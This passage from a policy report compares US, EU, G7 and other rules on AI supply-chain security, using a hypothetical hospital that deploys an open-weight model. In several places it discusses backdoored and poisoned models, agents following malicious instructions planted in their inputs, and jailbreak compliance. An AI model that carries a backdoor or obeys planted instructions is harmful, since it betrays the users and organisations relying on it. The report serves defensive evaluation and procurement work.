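The framework may also take a long time. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update but none for the framework itself. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and took years to finalise.

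Section 1532, by contrast, restricts models according to who made them, regardless of how secure they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises it as a ban on using or acquiring the listed systems. A DeepSeek model would still be banned if it had a valid signature and a clean test record. Suppliers therefore need good records of each model's lineage, because a renamed or fine-tuned copy may not reveal its origin. Whether the ban covers such a copy could become a legal question.

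### Orders inside the Pentagon

Since then the executive branch has added its own rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, in a form "analogous to the SBOM". The instruction also requires approved AI services to guarantee by contract that they won't train outside models on government data, and to allow audits of their use. These rules are compulsory for the department's staff, and suppliers must meet them to do business with it.

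A presidential memorandum of 5 June is broader. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), it directs national security agencies to use contract clauses ensuring that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or materially modify an AI system they rely on. This is much stricter than the 30 days' notice of model changes that St Anne's might request. Taken literally, it would rule out most ordinary hosted models, because a vendor that runs a model on its own machines can always change it. Agencies would have to run the model themselves or control the vendor's installation, and they would still need a way to accept security fixes.

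Two senators have proposed further requirements for some Pentagon AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would cover suppliers whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report on their supply chain security and their protection of model weights, and recertify at least every 90 days. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in September and will not be binding unless it becomes law.

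### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these ideas law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. Their providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, such as the downloaded model in a system built on OpenScribe. The Act doesn't prescribe a hash, a signature or a number of tests.

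High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment. A model that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but one that drafts letters for a doctor to correct may not be. If St Anne's letter model were high-risk, the hospital could be both a deployer, which uses the system, and a provider, which has the heavier duties. ETSI points out that system operators can become providers under the Act if they change a system.

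These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, mainly to document the model and publish a summary of its training content. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If OpenScribe-7B had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23, roughly a sixteenth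 of the threshold. Its developer would probably have no security duty under this rule, even though thousands of hospitals might download the model.

### A standard that would count in court

Because Article 15 is so general, much depends on harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these and publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why the system falls short.

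EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. ETSI describes it as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but this describes its purpose and gives a provider no presumption of conformity. The Commission assigned the standards for high-risk systems to two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. Delays to these standards were a main reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. Until the Official Journal lists a standard for Article 15, a provider can use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice but has to show for itself that it meets the article's requirements.

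### The Cyber Resilience Act's short SBOM

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, with exceptions that include medical devices covered by their own regulation. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026 and to meet its other requirements from 11 December 2027, including drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format.

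The SBOM has to cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly. An SBOM that met only this legal minimum would not have helped the hospital find the faulty unpacking library, because that library was inside another one. Manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to customers, though authorities can demand it. The Act has no list of fields for training data or model lineage, so the G7 elements for AI remain voluntary.

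### Penalties so far

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both set fines for breaches, but several of the provisions described above are too new to have been enforced, and it is unclear whether anyone has used the rest in an audit or certification. No authority can yet penalise a provider for breaching Article 15's high-risk duties. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. No one can bring a claim against a contractor under Section 1513 until the Pentagon writes it into contracts.

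The closest American precedents concern ordinary cybersecurity. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports that the US Justice Department regularly settled in 2025 with companies that had accepted security clauses in government contracts without investing enough to understand and follow them. The department relies on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Freshfields expects a similar pattern for AI suppliers.

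The NSA and its partners recommend certificates for training data that cover only "known" problems, so a developer can benefit from not looking for them. The False Claims Act could close this loophole if the government made such a certificate a condition of payment. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer that had avoided looking might not be able to rely on the word "known".

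## Where the guidance agrees and where it differs

A hospital that follows the guidance has to work with several documents. The table compares five of them on six checks. "Required" means the text uses "shall". "Mentioned" means the check appears only as an example or as something a supplier might report.

| Check | Eight-nation guidance | *AI Data Security* | G7 minimum elements | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST SP 800-218A |
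|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Required for public data | Recommended |
| Model hashes | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| Digital signatures | Recommended | Recommended for data | Recommended for the inventory | Absent | Recommended |
| Inventory | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| Testing before approval | Recommended | Recommended | Mentioned | Required | Recommended |
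| Monitoring in use | Recommended | Recommended | Mentioned | Recommended, with logging required | Recommended |

The last column covers only NIST's secure development practices for generative AI, because the agency's overlays and cybersecurity profile are unfinished. The draft profile takes a similar approach and, according to the National Law Review, extends checks on suppliers to the provenance and integrity of data.

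Most of the gaps reflect each document's subject. *AI Data Security* is about data, so it has no advice on hashing weights. The G7 list describes an inventory, so it includes testing and monitoring only as things to record. The absence of signatures from ETSI's standard is harder to explain this way, because the standard calls for others to be able to verify a model's authenticity.

Documents with the same mark can also give quite different advice. For data provenance, the eight agencies recommend choosing models whose documentation lists their data sources, and they say full tracking of changes is still being developed. *AI Data Security* recommends that organisations build such tracking now.

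### How independent the agreement is

Many of the same agencies signed several of these documents, so the broad agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if each agency had studied the problem separately.

| Agency | Eight-nation guidance | *AI Data Security* | G7 elements | July 2026 SBOM elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CISA (US) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
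| NSA (US) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada, Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| France, Germany, Italy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No | No |

No agency signed all four documents, and the UK's cyber centre is the only one that signed all of the first three. The European standard was developed from a British government code, so British bodies had a part in four of the five documents in the first table.

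The table also shows why a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. CISA didn't sign the eight-nation guidance, but it co-wrote *AI Data Security*, which that guidance refers readers to for more advice on data. The UK's cyber centre didn't sign the July 2026 SBOM elements, but it signed the G7 list two months earlier, and several definitions in the two texts match almost word for word.

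One of those shared definitions is mistaken when applied to models. CISA's July text defines a component's hash as the result of hashing an "executable component artifact", which makes sense for a program. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group uses the same phrase for models and gives the weights as an example of what to hash, although a file of weights is not executable. The group probably took the wording from CISA's public draft of August 2025, the month in which the G7 experts began work on their list.

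NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) also has shared authorship, with a CISA employee among its six authors.

The agencies also cite one another. ETSI cites four sources for its supply-chain principle, from CISA, the UK's cyber centre, the Australian Signals Directorate and OWASP. The G7 group's three references are its own earlier statement and two publications by the UK's cyber centre. ETSI and the eight agencies also cite one of those two publications, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023).

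The eight signatures show that eight agencies read the advice and were willing to put their names to it, but a hospital shouldn't count them as eight separate findings that a check works. Some of the texts were also reviewed more widely. CISA took public comments on its draft before publishing the July elements, and ETSI put its standard through a three-month approval process from September to December 2025.

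Agreement between guidance documents also helps suppliers, even if some of the advice was copied from one document to another. If customers in eight countries all ask for a model's hash, the developer can publish it once.

### Whether the supplier proves or the buyer checks

The eight agencies write mainly for buyers. In NCSC-NZ's edition, each main risk comes with a "key question", such as how an organisation makes sure that nobody has maliciously modified its model. Readers can use these questions to decide what to ask a vendor, but vendors don't have to answer. St Anne's could get a reply from its dictation company, but OpenScribe's developer, which gave its model away, might not respond.

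NSA, CISA, FBI and partners give more responsibility to the supplier. They say developers of foundation models need to be able to give assurances about their data, and buyers should review a developer's security claims before accepting the model. Reviewing claims takes much less work than testing a model, but it only works if the developer supports the claims with evidence.

Under the ETSI standard, the developer must test the model before release, and the operator must test the system before deployment. If a developer finds a security threat that it can't resolve, it must tell operators, who must tell their users. For example, if OpenScribe's developer discovered a backdoor and couldn't remove it, it would have to warn St Anne's, and the hospital would have to warn its doctors. But the developer of a free download may not know who its operators are, so it would have to publish the warning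 and hope they saw it.

The standard also covers changes to a hosted model, which the eight agencies leave out of their suggested contract terms. Developers "should" help operators respond to changes, for example by offering preview access or fixed versions of the service, and "shall" notify them of security updates. Operators "shall" tell users before they update a model. If the dictation company replaced its model for reasons unrelated to security, St Anne's might therefore have to tell its doctors about an update the company had not announced to the hospital. The 30-day notice clause would prevent this.

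### One signature, two verdicts

The documents differ most in how precisely they specify cryptography. ETSI asks for "cryptographic hashes" without naming an algorithm, and the eight agencies would accept a checksum. NIST lets developers choose based on their judgement of the risk. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST SP 800-218A*, NIST's examples of extra protection for weights range from hashes and signatures to approval by several people and storage on disconnected machines.

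The G7 group says more specifically that an inventory should name its hash algorithm using a public list of standard names, and that a relevant authority should have approved the algorithm. Approval matters because the list includes old algorithms, such as MD5, for which attackers can produce two different files with the same hash. For signatures, the group points to approved methods in American, European and international standards.

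One of those is NIST's Digital Signature Standard, which includes ECDSA, while *AI Data Security* calls for quantum-resistant signatures on training data. If St Anne's signed its inventory and its 4,000 fine-tuning letters with the same ECDSA key, the signature on the inventory would satisfy the G7 text, but the signature on the letters would not meet *AI Data Security*. The two texts cover different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a hospital that wanted one signing system for both would have to choose a quantum-resistant method.

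ANSSI's *G7* (2026) reports that the G7 agencies published a separate statement, negotiated by Canada, on moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The statement offers practical guidance to technical leaders in medium and large enterprises.

Germany has gone further for ordinary software. Technical guideline TR-03183-2 on SBOMs, from its cybersecurity agency BSI, specifies SHA-512 as the hash for each deployable component. Two inventories of the same file will then contain the same value, so software can compare them directly. If one inventory used SHA-256 and the other SHA-512, someone would need the file itself to check whether the entries matched. But if researchers find a weakness in SHA-512, everyone has to change at once.

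### Certificates and records

Only *AI Data Security* asks suppliers to certify that their data or systems are free from known compromised data. The G7 group includes an element for datasets' provenance but none for declaring them free from such data, and the eight agencies look for transparency about sources.

ETSI starts from a different assumption, that the discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)", so it requires developers to record where public data came from and how they used it. Unlike a certificate, which reflects a judgement made on the day someone signs it, these records can become more useful later. If researchers announced next year that a certain website had been serving poisoned pages in March, a developer could use good records, but not a certificate, to check whether it had copied the site that month.

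The European approach seems better for web-scale data, because no one can vouch for every page. A certificate could still make sense for a small dataset that someone has read, such as the hospital's letters.

### When nobody knows where the data came from

OpenScribe's original training data is unknown, which is common among open-weight models. None of the five documents forbids St Anne's from using the model, but some involve more work than others.

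| Guidance | What St Anne's would do about OpenScribe |
|---|---|
| Eight-nation guidance | Prefer a model with documented sources; treat the download as untrusted |
| *AI Data Security* | Exercise caution if the developer gives no assurances about its data |
| G7 and July 2026 SBOM elements | Record the missing information as unknown |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and tell the doctors |

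"Exercise caution" is the weakest of these, because no one could tell afterwards whether the hospital had followed it. Writing "unknown" in an inventory takes a minute and helps whoever receives the model next, but it doesn't make the hospital think about the risk. ETSI's rule takes the most work and leaves a document that an auditor can read, though it could become a formality if staff copied the same justification for every model.

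*AI Data Security* comes closest to a ban when it advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly. Read strictly, this would stop nearly everyone except the largest developers from training on web crawls. The agencies don't extend the advice to downloading models that others trained on web crawls, although the organisation then knows even less about the data.

### France, Singapore and China

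France and Singapore have their own guides, and the eight agencies list both as further reading. France's guide, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (ANSSI, 2025), advises organisations to map their AI supply chain and to match a system's autonomy to the results of a risk analysis. The G7 list has no element for autonomy, so an organisation following both texts would have to record a system's autonomy elsewhere.

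Guidelines published by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency in October 2024 set out what organisations should achieve at each stage of a system's life, and a companion guide lists measures they can choose from. Both documents are voluntary. Keeping them separate lets the agency update the measures without rewriting the guidelines, which is sensible because a scanner can become outdated within months. But two organisations could both follow the guidelines while using few of the same measures.

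China's standards are much more prescriptive about training data. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 text requires providers to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject any source with too high a share of illegal or harmful content. People then have to inspect a random sample of the collected data. Providers must not use purchased data unless the seller can provide commitments and supporting evidence about the data's source, quality and safety.

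That last rule prohibits use when provenance is missing, at least for purchased data. None of the five documents in the first table does this. The rule is also easier to enforce than a request for caution, because an inspector can ask to see the seller's papers.

China's definition of harmful content includes political material that the government forbids, and sampling can estimate how common such material is. The sampling rule isn't meant for finding backdoors, and sampling is nearly useless against rare poison. Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that worked in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If inspectors read 5,000 documents chosen at random, they have about a 1.2% chance of seeing any of the 250. The poisoned share, 0.00025%, would also be far below any plausible limit on harmful content.

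### What the guidance says about ownership

Some governments also judge suppliers by their country or owner. The eight agencies discuss this briefly. They list ownership among the things to assess, because control and influence "can affect performance or bias and may change over time", and tell organisations to be aware of data that may be sent to, processed in or stored in a foreign location. They don't name any country or say which owners should concern a buyer.

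French guidance is more specific about hosting. In its 2024 recommendations for generative AI, ANSSI prefers services qualified under SecNumCloud for systems in a public cloud. The scheme limits ownership and control by non-EU companies, partly to stop foreign governments using their own laws to obtain the data, so an American cloud company could fail to qualify even with excellent security.

Neither the G7 list nor the July 2026 SBOM elements has a field for a supplier's country or owner, so staff can only look up the producer by name. The G7 group allows several producers, including the companies that trained a model and those that fine-tuned it. In the July elements, CISA and its partners say that an inventory should name only one producer for each component. If a company in Ohio fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and sells it under a new name, an inventory that follows only the July elements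 could truthfully list the Ohio company as the producer. Under the G7 list, the description of the model's lineage should also reveal DeepSeek, if the inventory's author fills it in honestly.

A Pentagon contractor that relied on the first inventory could break the ban on DeepSeek's AI without knowing it.

### Evidence about Chinese models

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, and that the models complied more often with harmful requests when testers used known jailbreaks.

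These findings are technical, and a buyer could use them without knowing where the models came from. An American model with the same results would put a hospital at the same risk. A later DeepSeek release might do better, so staff would need to check tests of the version they planned to use. The findings also don't show that anyone planted a backdoor, since a developer that put less effort into safety training could produce the same weaknesses.

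The center is part of a government that competes with China in AI, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation of its results. Confirmation is easier than usual here because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

### Should origin count?

The best reason to consider a model's origin is that tests can miss backdoors. A supplier that planted one would know the trigger, and a buyer probably wouldn't find it. If technical checks can't rule out a backdoor, it is reasonable to ask who made the model, what they might want and what their government could force them to do.

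Suppose staff think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that supplier A planted a backdoor and a 1 in 100 chance that supplier B did. They test both models with a method that finds 60% of planted backdoors, and the test finds nothing in either.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.1% | 1% |
| After a clean result from a test that finds 60% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| After a clean result from a test that finds 99% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

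B's model is still riskier than A's untested model after the weaker test, but safer after the stronger one. Origin therefore matters most when the technical evidence is poor, as it usually is for backdoors today.

The weakness of this argument is the first row, because its numbers are invented and nobody has good data to replace them. A buyer who strongly suspects one country before testing will still strongly suspect it afterwards, because the available tests are too weak to change that.

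A supplier's country of origin is also little help in predicting the attacks described in earlier sections. Anyone in any country can post poisoned comments that end up in an American company's training data. The malicious releases of LiteLLM reached customers through a supplier they trusted, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. A hospital that bought only from friendly countries and skipped its other checks would have been exposed to all of these attacks.

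American suppliers can also be designated supply-chain risks. In 2026, a dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic centred on limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute did not start with evidence that someone had tampered with a model.

That use of the term goes far beyond poisoned data and altered files. A customer has reason to care whether a supplier might restrict or withdraw a service it depends on, but hashes and backdoor tests don't address that risk. The remedies are clear contract terms, a second supplier, or a model the customer can run itself. Using one label for both risks makes it hard for other buyers to know what a designation means. A hospital might stop using a sound model because of the label, or start ignoring such labels altogether.

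How much origin matters also depends on what the hospital is buying. The dictation company receives patients' recordings, can change its model at any time and has to obey the courts of its own country. St Anne's should ask who owns the company and where it keeps the recordings. OpenScribe's weights are a fixed file on a machine that can't contact OpenScribe's developer, so the developer's government can't use the weights to read patients' records or alter the weights after the download. The remaining risk is that the developer put something harmful into the file before releasing it.

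Ownership can change without any change to the file. If another company bought OpenScribe's developer, release 5 might still arrive under the old name and signing identity. St Anne's could record the owner beside the signer in its model registry and check the owner again before approving each release.
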